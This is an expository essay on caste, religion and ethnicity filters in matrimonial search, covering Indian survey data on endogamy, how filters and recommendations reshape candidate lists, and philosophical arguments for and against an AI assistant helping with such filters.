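# Caste, religion and ethnicity filters in AI-assisted matrimonial search

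## How caste works in marriage and in matrimonial search

A caste filter in matrimonial search sorts possible spouses by their hereditary group. Most marriages in India, and many in its diaspora, are between members of the same group, and families have long used matchmakers, newspaper columns and websites to find such partners. People now also use AI assistants, pasting in profiles and asking for the ones from their own community or asking the assistant to exclude a particular community. Others ask it to sort by religion, or by an ethnic or regional group such as Bengali. The assistant can comply, refuse, or help with part of the request. Much of the argument over which it should do depends on facts about what caste is and how a filter changes a list of people.

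### Varna, jati and rank

Caste is a hereditary social hierarchy. It began among Hindus, but Pew Research Center's *Religion in India* (2021) found that nearly all Indians in every major religion now identify with a caste. A Muslim or Sikh profile may therefore list a caste as well as a religion.

The English word "caste" can mean either *varna* or *jati*. A varna is one of the four broad classes of classical Hindu texts. *Sima Alunty* (Naik, Kar and colleagues, 2026), an audit of how language models rate marriage profiles, lists them from highest to lowest as Brahmins (priests and teachers), Kshatriyas (rulers and warriors), Vaishyas (traders and merchants) and Shudras (labourers). A jati is one of the thousands of actual birth groups, often with a traditional occupation and a home region. Jati is the relevant group for marriage. *Inter-Caste, Inter-Ethnic and Inter-Religious Marriages in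 India* (Dongardive and Nagdeve, 2023) gives the traditional rule that a Hindu marries within the jati to keep the caste pure. Marrying within one's own group is called endogamy.

A field marked "community" on a matrimonial site usually means jati, and two people of the same varna can belong to different jatis. "Community" is also a gentler word than caste, and it does describe part of what families care about. The Hindu American Foundation, an advocacy group, writes of thousands of "communities or castes" with their own orally transmitted traditions and shared history. But these communities are also ranked. Naik and colleagues call this a "graded hierarchy", in which each caste ranks above some and below others.

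Dalits, the castes that others once treated as "untouchable", are outside the four varnas and rank below them. Dalit castes also have a hierarchy among themselves. In the southern state of Telangana, the Dakkali caste, itinerant storytellers who lived on grain and leftovers from Madiga families, traditionally ranked below the Madigas and other Dalits, according to Open Magazine's *Telangana Caste Survey Finds Inter-Caste Marriage Remains Rare*.

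Indian law recognises the Scheduled Castes (SC), a category that covers most Dalit groups, the Scheduled Tribes (ST) and the Other Backward Classes (OBC). People outside all three belong to the General Category. The government reserves university places and public jobs for the first three. In Pew's survey, 25% of adults placed themselves in the SC category, 9% in ST, 35% in OBC and about 30% in the General Category, including 4% who were Brahmin. Each category contains many jatis, sometimes hundreds. Families use both jatis and legal categories in matrimonial search, so one family may ask for a single jati while another writes "no SC" and rules out a whole legal category.

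Many Hindus also follow a rule against marrying someone of the same *gotra*, a lineage within the caste. A family therefore looks for a match within its jati but outside its gotra, and the résumé it circulates may give both. The gotra rule works like a ban on marrying cousins and does not rank one lineage above another, so an assistant would be wrong to treat every question about lineage as a caste filter.

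### Arranged marriage and its go-betweens

In an arranged marriage, the two families look for the match, check each other's standing and settle the terms, while the couple's say varies. The best national evidence comes from the India Human Development Survey (IHDS), which covered about 42,000 households in 2011–12. Of the married women surveyed, 73% said that parents or other relatives had chosen their husband, and almost 70% first met him on the day of the wedding or of the later ceremony after which the couple live together. The economists Tridip Ray, Arka Roy Chaudhuri and Komal Sahai report these figures in ThePrint's *Chances of an inter-caste marriage go up if groom's mother is educated*.

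Younger women report having more say in choosing a husband. India Human Development Survey Forum's *Data for Development* (2026) gives early results from the third round, of 2022–24, in which 12% of women aged 25 to 29 had chosen their husband themselves and 67% had chosen him jointly with their parents. The same newsletter puts joint choice at 60% for 2011–12, which is inconsistent with the figure of 73% chosen by relatives unless the questions or age groups differ. The researchers are also still cleaning the newest data. Even so, young women probably do have more say than before.

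Families relied on go-betweens to find strangers of the right caste for marriage. *The Digital Ghatak* (Sen, 2026), an ethnographic study of the marriage market in Kolkata, describes the *ghataks*, matchmakers who kept family registers and lineage histories and balanced caste against class and reputation. Hyperallergic's *The Caste Bias of Tech Platforms* mentions other go-betweens across India, including marriage bureaus that particular castes set up for their own members and neighbourhood "aunties" who match the families before they match the couple. Newspaper advertisements, introduced in the nineteenth century, reached more people than any ghatak did. Matrimonial sites later extended the search across borders, though newspapers still run matrimonial columns.

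Matrimonial websites extended the reach of matchmaking and also changed how caste was recorded. A ghatak, or matchmaker, kept track of caste from memory and in registers. Families had long exchanged a "biodata", a short marriage résumé with age, education, work and family background. According to Naik and colleagues, the websites made caste an explicit, standardised and searchable attribute of every profile. Some companies also run sub-sites for a single community, which limit the profiles to that community before anyone searches.

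A columnist in The Indian Express reports that some popular dating apps for younger Indians now let users disclose caste or filter by it. Such apps had seemed to offer a way out of this because their users choose for themselves. She also came across Brahman Connect, which offers young Brahmins singles' events, professional networking and a matrimonial section, all with slick, youthful branding. Her column describes what appeared in her own feed, so it is evidence that such products exist, but not of how many people use them.

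The newest matchmakers are AI programs that interview their clients. Hindustan Times' *Cheat code*, from July 2026, describes several. Wavelength launched in April with a chat companion named Wave, which talks with users over weeks and suggests profiles; one 23-year-old in Bengaluru had received more than 30. Knot.Dating, where subscriptions start at ₹50,000, puts clients through a 15-minute AI call and analyses their tone and pace of speech along with their answers. Most of the questions in the newspaper's account concern temperament and taste, but on Flutrr a user can ask for a "Bengali girl" of a given height and hair length who loves to travel, which makes ethnicity one criterion among several. The matrimonial site IITIIMShaadi, according to Financial Express, lets people describe the partner they want in everyday language instead of using rigid filters. Users can name a caste in that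 kind of search even if the site has no caste field.

### How many marriages cross caste

The India Human Development Survey (IHDS) asked one married woman aged 15 to 49 in each household whether her husband's family was of the same caste as her birth family. ThePrint reports that 5.82% of marriages in the 2011–12 survey were inter-caste. Economists who grouped the marriages by year found that the rate stayed around 5% from 1970 to 2012, with no clear upward trend. The difference between urban and rural areas was not statistically significant, and richer households had fewer inter-caste marriages than poor ones.

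Even among the inter-caste marriages, parents or relatives alone had arranged almost 63%. *Whose education matters*, the underlying paper, found no association between the couple's own schooling and marrying out of caste. However, ten more years of schooling for the husband's mother was associated with a rise of 1.86 percentage points in the rate of inter-caste marriage, an increase equal to about a third of the average rate. In the Maryland Population Research Center's *Endogamy still dominant in Indian marriages*, Sonalde Desai, one of the survey's principal investigators, also attributes the persistence of endogamy to the family's control over the decision.

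The figure is much higher in a second national survey, the National Family Health Survey, in which husbands and wives state their caste category separately. Dongardive and Nagdeve found that 16.4% of couples in the 2019–21 round differed in caste category. An earlier analysis of the 2005–06 round put the share at 11%, according to NCAER's *Just 5% of Indian marriages are inter-caste*.

The health survey should give the lower figure, not the higher one, because it records only the broad official categories. Spouses who differ by category almost always differ by jati too, and many couples cross jati within one category. Either women under-report marriages outside their caste when an interviewer asks directly, or spouses of the same caste give different official labels. The second probably explains much of the gap, since the most common mismatch in the 2019–21 data was between OBC and "none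 of these", the distinction people most easily get wrong. But no one has established the cause, and "about 5%" is best read as the share of women who regard their own marriage as crossing caste.

The newest large count supports the lower figure. In 2024, Telangana government enumerators visited households with about 35.5 million people, 97% of the state's population, and had residents choose their caste from a list of 242. According to Open Magazine, about 5.6% of households reported an inter-caste marriage. The share was 5.8% among General castes, 4.9% among Scheduled Castes, 4.7% among Backward Classes and 3.2% among Scheduled Tribes. These are shares of households, not of marriages, so they are not exactly comparable with the IHDS figures. Rates vary more between individual castes than between these broad groups. Rediff's *Inter-caste marriages* (2026) reports the highest rate among Iyengars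 and Iyers, who are Brahmins, and lower rates among land-owning castes such as the Velamas and Reddys.

A national figure of this kind is unlikely to appear soon. The third IHDS round has not yet produced one, and Pew Research Center's *Measuring caste in India* notes that the government never released the caste data it collected in 2011 because of doubts about their quality. Census 2027 will be the first comprehensive count of castes since 1931, according to Pramanick's *Can A Country Question Its Caste* (2026).

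People's views on intercaste marriage are consistent with how they marry. Pew Research Center interviewed 29,999 Indian adults between November 2019 and March 2020. Of these, 64% said it was very important to stop women in their community from marrying into another caste, and 62% said the same about men. Majorities in all the major caste groups gave this answer, and Dalits gave it nearly as often as General Category respondents. Answers differed far more by region. In central India, 82% said it was very important to stop men from marrying into another caste, compared with 35% in the South. Roughly half of the most educated respondents still gave this answer.

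Among Hindus, objections to interfaith marriage were slightly more common than objections to inter-caste marriage. 67% thought it very important to stop Hindu women from marrying outside their religion, and 65% said the same of Hindu men. Among Muslims, the corresponding shares were 80% and 76%. Interfaith marriages are also rarer than inter-caste marriages, accounting for 2.9% of couples in the 2019–21 health survey.

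Pew also found that 72% of respondents who were not from Scheduled Castes or Tribes would accept a Scheduled Caste neighbour. Many people who would live next door to a Dalit family would therefore not marry into one. This is equally consistent with a wish to preserve shared customs and with a caste hierarchy that has weakened in public but persists at home, and survey answers aren't enough to distinguish the two.

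### What a filter does to a list

Suppose a site has ten thousand profiles, three hundred of them from the user's jati. A *hard filter* on that jati removes the other 9,700, usually including people who left the caste field blank, and the user never sees them. A *soft preference* for the same jati moves the three hundred towards the top without removing anyone, so someone from another caste who matches well on work, city and age can still appear on the first page.

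The matrimonial site Jeevansathi says that the share of its users who set caste as a strict preference fell from 91% in 2016 to 54% in 2025, as reported in ThePrint's *Only 54% Indians are now looking to marry within caste, says report*. These are a company's figures about its own customers, and users who relax the setting may still marry within their caste.

The *default setting* determines the results for users who never change it. If the form opens with the user's own community already ticked, a user who clicks straight through applies a hard filter without choosing to. If it opens on "any", that user sees profiles from every community.

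Recommendations can favour a caste even when the user has set no caste preference. In collaborative filtering, the program records which profiles a user opens, then shows profiles that resemble them or that similar users opened. If the first few profiles opened happen to share a community tag, the next batch will tend to include more with that tag, and the user's clicks within that batch reinforce the pattern. Sen argues that Kolkata's matrimonial platforms steer people towards endogamous matches through this loop. Her evidence comes from ethnography and advertisements, not the platforms' code, so the mechanism is plausible but the size of its effect is unknown. She also points out that a filter can select for caste without naming it, because "good family background" can be code for both caste and class.

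On the matrimonial apps that Hyperallergic looked at, users could also filter who saw their profiles, making them visible to some castes and invisible to others. People from an excluded caste then receive no rejection, because they never see the profile.

### What an assistant adds, and an example

A general assistant works from whatever the user pastes in, without a database or a caste field. The material may be biodatas in several formats and languages, with caste stated in some, implied in others and missing from the rest. The assistant can put the details into a table, draft the user's own biodata (and ask whether to include caste), shorten a long list of candidates, and advise on whom to meet. A website's filter only compares one field with another, whereas an assistant can interpret a vague instruction, infer what a profile leaves out and give reasons for preferring one person to another.

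The rest of this discussion uses an invented case. A 29-year-old woman in Pune gives an AI assistant 40 profiles. Twelve list no caste. Of the 28 that do, nine are from her community, four are Dalit and 15 are from other communities. Her parents want "our community only".

Taken literally, that instruction is an *inclusion request*, which asks for people of a named group, usually the user's own. If the parents had said "no SC", it would be an *exclusion request*, which names a group to leave out. To carry out that exclusion, the assistant has to know which jati names fall under the legal category SC, since a profile may give only the jati. With either instruction, the resulting list depends on how the assistant treats the 12 blanks.

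| Instruction | Profiles left if blanks drop out | Profiles left if blanks stay in |
|---|---|---|
| "Our community only", as a hard filter | 9 | 21 |
| "No SC", as a hard filter | 24 | 36 |
| "Our community first", as a soft preference | 28 | 40 |

Both hard filters remove the four Dalit profiles. The inclusion request also removes the 15 profiles from other communities, while the exclusion request keeps them, even though they too are from outside the family's jati. The exclusion request therefore sorts by caste rank, and would be of little use to a family that cared only about shared customs.

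Nine is a short list, and some of the 12 who left the field blank may well belong to the community, so the user will probably ask next which ones do. This is an *inference request*, in which the user wants the assistant to sort people by a caste they have not stated, guessing from surname, home town or language. Some of the 12 may have skipped the field out of haste and others on principle, and the assistant cannot tell which from their profiles.

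Finally, the woman or her mother may paste in two profiles and ask which man would suit the family better. This is a *judgement request*, in which the assistant has to say which match is better. If one of the men is Dalit and the assistant rates him lower on "family fit", caste has influenced the answer even if nobody mentioned it.

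## The case for helping with the filter

The simplest response to the woman in Pune is to give her the nine profiles she asked for. People who favour this argue that choosing a spouse is the most personal choice anyone makes, and that none of the 40 men is entitled to be considered. She may turn a man down over his height, job or family without explaining why. An assistant that first asks whether her criteria are good enough takes over her decision.

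Philosophers who defend this view have mostly written about race and attraction. Defenders of endogamy itself tend to be families and community organisations, who appeal to custom and home life. These arguments are independent, so a person can accept some and reject others.

### Intimate liberty

A person may reject a suitor for any reason, so she may also ask for help in doing it. A helper who refuses because he dislikes her reason is judging a choice that is hers to make. The assistant should therefore apply the filter.

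In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a man who loses a woman to a cleverer and better-looking rival who did nothing to earn his brains or looks. Nozick thought the loser had no legitimate complaint against anyone. He held that this is also true when unequal chances result from many people choosing as they please, which is how a defender would describe a marriage market where most families prefer their own caste. Nicholas D. Smith, answering a question about racial preferences on AskPhilosophers in 2010, argued that nobody has a right to another person's attraction, so not being attracted to someone doesn't deny them an equal right.

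In the newspaper column *Racism in relationships prominent*, the philosopher Stephen Kershnar (2017) suggests that race-based preferences might be morally neutral, though he grants that they tend to segregate people and produce racial disparities. He argues that women's preference for their own group doesn't intuitively seem wrong, which will persuade only readers who share that intuition.

Many people don't accept Kershnar's view. Mitchell and Wells, in *Race, Romantic Attraction, and Dating* (2018), describe two widely held beliefs that are hard to reconcile: that people may exclude those they find unattractive, and that it is wrong to keep a racially exclusive dating pool. *Racialized Sexual Discrimination* flatly rejects Kershnar's view, at least for white people who discriminate against Black people, and calls such discrimination always deeply wrong. In *Why Yellow Fever Isn't Flattering*,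 Robin Zheng argues that a preference for Asian women would be objectionable even if it came from personal taste and involved no stereotype, because of how it affects them.

A defender can grant all of this and still say that people have a right to make some choices they ought not to make. Steuwer (2024), in *Private discrimination, marriage markets, and caste*, notes that anti-discrimination law already permits racial discrimination in dating, marriage and friendship, even where such discrimination is morally wrong.

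But Steuwer also makes the most damaging objection to the liberty argument. He places matrimonial companies between intimacy and commerce, which the law commonly regulates. He argues that the reasons for regulating commerce extend to these companies, and that the state should ban them from letting customers filter by caste. Families would remain free to reject whomever they liked. His objection is to the step from "she may choose" to "others should help her choose", which Nozick's example doesn't support. Nozick's suitor was also rejected for his looks and intelligence, whereas centuries of force helped to produce caste rank. It is therefore harder to justify rejections based on caste with a theory that justifies outcomes by the free choices behind them.

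The defenders' best reply is that an assistant differs from a matrimonial site. A site decides which fields every customer sees, while an assistant reading 40 biodatas does what a cousin might do for one family. That difference is real, but an AI company's choice about how its assistant answers affects millions.

Hannah Arendt's *Reflections on Little Rock* (1959), an essay on school desegregation in the American South, only partly supports the defenders. Arendt called the right to marry whomever one wishes an elementary human right and ranked it above the right to vote. She also wrote that in social life "discrimination is as indispensable a social right as equality is a political right", and gave the example of a holiday resort for Jews only. However, she was defending interracial marriages, which many American states then treated as crimes. She also distinguished social life from private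 life, where people choose a friend or a spouse for being unlike anyone else and not for qualities that a group shares. A caste filter selects for a shared quality, so on her account it is social discrimination and not a private choice.

Arendt would still have kept the government out of it. She made an exception for services that everyone needs to work and live, such as buses and hotels in business districts, and said that these must be open to all. A general AI assistant may or may not be such a service, but it becomes more like one as more people rely on it.

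Defenders also oppose outside vetting of partner choice on practical grounds, because in India it often falls on couples who marry outside their caste or religion. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Love under Watch* describes rules in Uttar Pradesh that let couples register a marriage only in a district where one of them or their parents live, and that require an affidavit from the priest and a video of the ceremony. These rules make it harder to elope. The Hub's *The Parental Veto* recounts the case of Hadiya, an adult woman whose voluntary marriage was invalidated by the Kerala High Court, which gave custody of her to her father. The Supreme Court overruled the High Court months later. An AI company is not a state, but an operator could direct an assistant's habit of questioning partner criteria at interfaith couples as easily as at caste filters.

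### Respect for a common practice

Most Indians marry within their caste, and most of those Pew surveyed, including most Dalits, want others to do the same. If the company that built the assistant has no special standing to correct people about a practice most of their society values, the assistant should treat caste as an ordinary part of arranging a marriage.

One difficulty is that Indians themselves disagree about the practice, so a company that defers to the majority is still taking a side. B. R. Ambedkar, the Dalit jurist who led the drafting of India's constitution, wrote in 1936 that "the real remedy for breaking caste is inter-marriage" (quoted in The Quint's *Forget ‘Sairat’, Caste Still a Factor When Fixing Marriages Online*). In a 2021 judgment reported by SCC Online, Justice Sanjay Kishan Kaul of the Supreme Court observed that educated young people were choosing their own partners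 and that intermarriage was possibly the way to reduce caste tensions.

The number of marriages within caste also overstates how many people believe in the practice. Neha, a professional in Delhi, told The Quint that she doesn't believe in caste but fills hers in on matrimonial sites because other families want a match from their own. If enough people reason as she does, a custom can survive after many who follow it no longer value it.

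Defenders can answer that the assistant takes no side by helping, since it will also help a user who writes "caste no bar". That is fair, but it would be equally fair if only a tenth of Indians wanted caste filters. The size of the majority gives the assistant a reason not to act shocked, but adds little else to the liberty argument.

### Continuity of family life

In an Indian arranged marriage, a bride often joins her husband's household, and the two families will share festivals, rites and meals for decades. Hyperallergic notes that the families' compatibility can matter more than the partners'. A caste filter is a reasonable way to find a compatible family if a common language, ritual and diet make such a household easier to live in and people of the same jati usually share them. The Hindu American Foundation's emphasis on community traditions supports this view.

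Some economic evidence fits this account. *Marry for What*, by Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, estimated the preferences of middle-class Indians who had placed matrimonial advertisements. It found a strong preference for marrying within the caste and none for marrying "up" into a higher one. People who cared only about rank should have wanted to marry up, so rank alone can't explain the preference. Rank could still matter, because a family that wants to avoid marrying down, and expects higher castes to refuse it, will also ask for its own caste.

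The Mooknayak's *Caste Endogamy*, published for Dalit History Month, argues that "compatibility" is rarely neutral, because caste, class and community expectations shape the idea of a suitable match before anyone meets. Sen, writing for CRFR, a research centre on families and relationships, similarly argues that matrimonial sites in Kolkata present upper-caste prejudice as technical optimisation. Caste is also a poor proxy for many of the things families mention. Suppose one man in the Pune file is a vegetarian Marathi speaker from another community, and another is from the right jati but grew up in New Jersey and eats beef. The caste filter removes the first man and keeps the second. A family that cares about food and language could filter on those directly.

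Defenders of the filter reply that profile fields cannot capture a way of life. A family may not realize which prayers, jokes and mourning customs it would miss until it has a daughter-in-law who doesn't know them. This is plausible, and it gives a family good reason to look first within its community. It is a weaker reason for a hard filter, which prevents the meetings that would reveal most of these differences.

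### Equal treatment

Suppose a Jewish user asks an assistant for Jewish matches and gets them, while a Tamil Brahmin user asks for matches from her own community and instead gets a paragraph on why caste is wrong. If the two requests are alike in the ways that matter, the assistant is treating the Hindu user worse. A similar complaint has come up in American disputes over caste, in which the Hindu American Foundation has sued California's civil rights agency for defining caste as part of Hinduism.

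In-group searches are common outside Hinduism too. Purohit, Gudimetla and Mukherjee's *Ethical Dilemmas of [Digital] Indian Matchmaking* mentions a site for Brahmins alongside one for Muslims, and concedes that exclusivity does not in itself violate fundamental rights. But nobody appears to have published a test of whether AI assistants refuse or lecture Hindu users more often than other users. Researchers could easily test this by sending the same request many times, changing only the name of the group, and comparing the answers.

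Even if such a test found a gap, differences between the requests might justify it. A search for a Jewish spouse doesn't rank anyone who isn't Jewish, whereas jatis are ranked, and a search by a member of a high-ranking jati can reflect that ranking. Equal treatment also doesn't determine whether the assistant should help with all these searches or refuse them all. Purohit and colleagues go on to condemn marriage filters for social identities in general, but an assistant that refused every such search would turn away small religious minorities that worry about dying out.

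Defenders of helping can still insist that the assistant treat comparable requests alike. If the objection to a caste filter is that castes are ranked, the closest parallel to a Brahmin who wants only Brahmins may be a white American who wants only white partners, and the assistant should answer both in the same way and tone. It should also not treat caste as a Hindu matter, since Indians of other religions have castes too. This gives a Hindu user good grounds to object to a lecture that other users don't get, but it doesn't entitle her to the filter.

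### Futility

Matrimonial sites offer a caste filter to anyone who registers. If the assistant declines, the user can run the same search elsewhere within minutes. Refusing takes up her time without helping anyone, including the men she excludes, so the assistant may as well comply.

Ajay Gupta, the founder of IITIIMShaadi, told The Quint that the site launched without a caste filter and added one after a market survey found that caste was still important to 40–50% of people. Leaving out the field also doesn't stop users from choosing by caste. The dating app Hinge lets users decide whether to include a surname, but Outlook reports that users say people who care about caste have ways of working it out. In an essay on Dalit women and dating published by TARSHI, an Indian organisation that works on sexuality, the writer Christina Dhanaraj doubts that apps without a caste field lead to more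 inter-caste unions.

Critics of the filters accept much of this but deny that it excuses the companies. After Shaadi.com dropped a filter for skin tone, The Swaddle's *Shaadi.com Removes Skin Tone Search Filter* conceded that removing the religion and caste filters would not cure bigotry, but argued that this did not excuse spreading it. Purohit and colleagues call the companies complicit because they make the sorting possible. Steuwer argues that a ban would be worthwhile even if it changed nobody's behaviour, since it would express the state's opposition to caste. That reason applies poorly to an AI company, which does not speak for a state and whose symbolic refusal would burden the user.

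The futility argument applies only to help that the user can easily get elsewhere. An assistant goes beyond what a site's filter offers when it guesses the caste of a man who left the field blank, or explains why one of two suitors would be a better match for a Brahmin family.

### The Dalit user who needs the filter

The people a refusal is supposed to protect also search for partners. Dhanaraj, who wrote "Swipe me left, I'm Dalit", says in another GenderIT piece that one partner left her because his parents couldn't accept that she was Dalit. Years later, another man told her that his family might accept her if she didn't behave like a Dalit. A Dalit writer in ThePrint finds it exhausting to scan every conversation for signs of casteism, such as a raised eyebrow at the word "reservation". The writer adds that many Dalits screen even Dalit partners by how seriously they take Ambedkar's ideals.

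A woman in this position might ask an assistant for Dalit men only, or ask it to leave out families from castes that have treated hers badly. Her reason is her safety, which none of the other arguments covers. If an assistant refuses every request that contains a caste name, it refuses hers, and she has to keep finding out one family at a time how they would treat her.

She could screen for hostility directly by asking the assistant to drop any family that states a caste requirement, but this would miss the family that sounds liberal and objects only once the couple are attached to each other, as Dhanaraj's partners' families seem to have done. A harder problem is that the assistant can't verify who is asking, so anyone who wants a caste filter could claim to need it for protection. A Dalit user's filter also isn't always about safety. The writer in ThePrint says that marrying outside one's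 Dalit sub-caste can upset a Dalit community too, and some of those sub-castes rank above others. The safety argument is a sufficient reason not to refuse every caste filter, but it doesn't support a dominant-caste family that writes "no SC".

### What the defenders would do in Pune

If asked for "our community only", those who favour helping would provide the nine matching profiles, probably with a note that 12 others left the community field blank. Some would first ask whether the wish is the woman's own or her parents', since the freedom to choose is hers.

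The case for helping is weaker if the parents say "no SC". The liberty argument is unchanged, because the four Dalit men have no more claim to be considered than they had before. *Are Racial Preferences in Dating Morally Defensible*, an article in a student journal, points out that a preference for one group also shuts others out. But the family can no longer appeal to continuity of ritual and diet, since it is now willing to meet men from other communities. A defender who relies on liberty alone will still comply, but one who relies on continuity no longer has a reason to.

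The 12 blanks are harder still, because the men's liberty now counts as well as the woman's. Some of them may have decided not to state a caste, and an assistant that guesses it from their surnames overrides that choice to serve hers. A defender can avoid this by having the assistant tell the woman to ask the families herself, which leaves each man free to answer or not.

The defenders object to an assistant that substitutes its judgement for hers. By the same reasoning, if she then asks which of two men would suit her family better, the assistant should not mark one down for his caste unless she asks it to.

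## The case for refusing it

Those who would refuse the woman in Pune argue that caste lasts because people marry within it, so anyone who finds her a husband from her own jati helps it last, however harmless her motives. The argument comes from B. R. Ambedkar, who made it in two texts written twenty years apart. Both are in *Dr. Babasaheb Ambedkar Writings and Speeches* (1979), the official edition of his works.

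### Endogamy as the mechanism of caste

Ambedkar read "Castes in India" to an anthropology seminar at Columbia University in May 1916. He began with four scholars' definitions of caste and rejected most of them. He argued that ideas of pollution come from priestly ritual in general and attach to caste only because the priests rank highest. He also argued that refusing to eat with outsiders is a result of living in a closed group, not its cause. The definition he liked best gave caste two features, membership by birth and a ban on marrying outside the group. He thought these amount to the same thing, since a group that bans outside marriage will contain only people born into it. He concluded that endogamy is the only feature peculiar to caste.

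He raised the objection that many peoples marry among themselves without forming castes. He answered that such groups live apart and have different cultures, whereas Indians share one culture, so endogamy in India divides a population that would otherwise merge. He also pointed to the gotra rule, which mixes groups together by requiring people to marry outside their lineage. On his account, a caste forms when a group adds to this older rule a requirement to marry within the group.

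A rule that people must marry within their group is hard to maintain, and much of Ambedkar's paper explains how groups do it. Suppose a closed group has equal numbers of marriageable men and women. Whenever a husband or wife dies, one person is left over. A widow, whom Ambedkar called the "surplus woman", might marry outside the group and break its boundary, or marry inside it and leave an unmarried girl without a husband. To prevent both, the group can burn her on her husband's funeral pyre, a custom known as *sati*, or forbid her to remarry.

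A widower, the "surplus man", threatens endogamy in the same way, but men make the rules and the group wants to keep him. Few widowers will stay celibate, and those who do add no children to the group. Since the women of marriageable age already have husbands, the group finds him a wife among girls who are still too young to marry. Ambedkar concluded that sati, enforced widowhood and girl marriage all arose to preserve endogamy, and that people only later began praising them as ideals of devotion.

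He thought the Brahmins had closed themselves off first, because they kept these three customs most strictly. Some groups then copied them for their prestige. Others had no choice, because in "closing themselves in" the Brahmins "closed others out". If group A marries only its own members, the members of group B have to marry each other.

Ambedkar's theory of how caste began is conjecture, and he offered to give it up if anyone could show it to be untenable. But the case for refusing depends only on the claim that caste would fade if people stopped marrying within it. That is plausible over the long run, although if children customarily took their father's caste, the names, and perhaps the ranks, could survive a good deal of intermarriage.

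### From the remedy to the matchmaker

In 1936 Ambedkar was due to address the Jat-Pat-Todak Mandal, a society of Hindu reformers in Lahore that wanted to end caste. The society cancelled its conference after seeing the speech, and he published it himself as "Annihilation of Caste". He argued that merging sub-castes might stop there and strengthen the larger castes, and that eating together had not weakened caste feeling among the many castes that already did so. He believed that only marriage turns strangers into kin, and that a divided society needs it more than one with many other ties.

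Extending this to a matchmaker is an inference. Hyperallergic makes it for matrimonial apps, treating their caste filters as a modern form of the exclusion that Ambedkar described. Applied to an AI assistant, the argument has four premises:

1. Caste survives only because most people marry within it.
2. Caste does serious harm to the people it ranks low.
3. An assistant that picks out same-caste candidates helps people to marry within caste.
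4. Nobody should knowingly help to sustain a serious harm when declining costs little.

It follows that the assistant should decline, whatever the user's motive. One woman may want a husband who knows her family's hymns, and another may despise Dalits, but if both marry within their caste, they contribute equally to keeping it closed.

Ambedkar expected "surplus" men and women, those who couldn't find a partner inside the group, to marry outside it, and he thought groups had adopted harsh customs to prevent this. A good search tool reduces the pressure to marry out without such customs. A family from a small jati, or one living abroad, might once have run out of candidates and looked outside the group. With a wide enough search, it can find a suitable engineer from its own jati in Toronto. The tool would then be supplying the partners that endogamy needs, though how often this happens would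 have to be measured.

The fourth premise is the easiest to attack. It also seems to condemn the caterer at a same-caste wedding. The usual reply would be that the caterer serves couples regardless of caste, while the assistant selects matches by caste, and this distinction is fair. A harder objection to answer is that one marriage does almost nothing to sustain caste, so the harm in any single request is tiny.

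### Bedi on justice in intimate life

The political theorist Sonu Bedi begins with what the rejected person loses. In *Sexual Racism* (2015), Bedi defines the term as ranking possible partners by race in ways that reinforce racial hierarchy or stereotypes, and argues that it is a social injustice as well as a private failing.

To show this, Bedi first argues that justice requires distributing the chance of a mutual romantic relationship fairly. The philosopher John Rawls held that justice governs "primary goods", the things rational people want whatever else they want, such as liberties, income and the basis for self-respect. Bedi adds intimacy to the list because nearly everyone seeks it, it supports self-respect, and money can't reliably buy it. He draws the same conclusion from Martha Nussbaum's theory of capabilities, which includes loving others among the things people must be able to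 do to live with dignity.

Bedi then argues that race limits this chance. On the American dating site OkCupid, compatibility scores were roughly even across racial groups, but reply rates differed, and black women and Asian men were the least likely to get messages or replies. Bedi infers that users were responding to race itself rather than to something it stood for.

Bedi argues that rejecting a partner for their race differs from rejecting one for their height, because American law and institutions, from slavery to segregated schools, sorted people by race and never by height. He still wouldn't let the state dictate anyone's choice of partner, because that choice is central to a person's identity and desire is largely beyond conscious control. His remedy, like Steuwer's for caste, applies to the websites, which he thinks should not offer searches by race. Bedi's later chapter, also called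 *Sexual Racism* (2019), likewise criticises platforms that steer users towards racial discrimination.

The philosopher Amia Srinivasan agrees with defenders of the filter that nobody has a right to another person's attraction. But in The Nation's *Desire in Our Times* she says that many people have a political complaint about desire, and that it is hard to voice without claiming to be owed anyone's desire. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Politics of Sexual Exclusion* (2019), a set of reading notes on one of her essays, suggests that sexual exclusion looks most like an injustice when it falls systematically on certain groups. On this view, the four Dalit men in the Pune file have no claim on the woman, but they can object to a practice that removes men like them from one file after another.

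Much of this also applies to caste. Nussbaum's list of protections against discrimination, which Bedi quotes, includes both caste and race. Bedi treats religion more leniently than race partly because a suitor can convert to another religion, but nobody can convert to another jati.

But Bedi also relies on the claim that racial preference has no justification beyond favouritism or disgust. Families say caste stands for diet, ritual and language, which is closer to the compatibility he accepts as a reason for religious preference. His argument is therefore weaker against "our community only", but it applies in full to "no SC", because the Scheduled Castes share a history of exclusion rather than a set of customs. Caste is the easier case for him in one respect, because a family that writes a caste rule into an advertisement before anyone has met can't say that unconscious desire controls its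 choice.

If everyone married within caste, Dalits could still marry each other, but they would have fewer people to choose from, and for some that loss is large. Vaibhav Wankhede writes in ThePrint's *Dalit dating in India is a choice between dignity and loneliness* that educated Dalits have a tiny dating pool because few young Dalits have had the same access to degrees and secure jobs as their upper-caste peers.

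### "SC/ST please excuse"

Matrimonial advertisements often word the exclusion politely. *Prejudice disguised as politeness* (The Hindu, 2015), by Suryakant Waghmore of the Tata Institute of Social Sciences, discusses several examples. One advertisement, for a Maratha woman, said that her parents had married across caste and that her family's values were liberal. It accepted several Brahmin groups, her own caste and one other, then added "OBC, SC/ST, please excuse". A Brahmin man with an income of 9.6 lakh rupees a year wanted a Hindu bride who was not SC or ST. A 42-year-old lecturer from the Lingayat Vani community, itself an OBC group, would accept any caste except SC or ST.

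Waghmore sees a new "purity line" in these advertisements. Families from castes above the line are becoming willing to marry into one another's castes, and they signal this by excluding everyone below it. He finds it strange that they use legal categories created to promote social justice to do so. *Caste No Bar*, an article about grooms abroad who seek brides in Kolkata, similarly argues that the phrase "caste no bar" allows a few kinds of inter-caste match but still excludes most.

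Ambedkar explained in 1936 why castes in the middle would join in. Each takes comfort in ranking above some other caste, and a caste that asks to marry into higher castes is told it must also marry into lower ones. However, Waghmore calls his own analysis preliminary, and a few advertisements can't show how common the formula is. Velivada's *Digital Discrimination Is A Reality* claims newspapers carry thousands of advertisements that use it, but gives no count.

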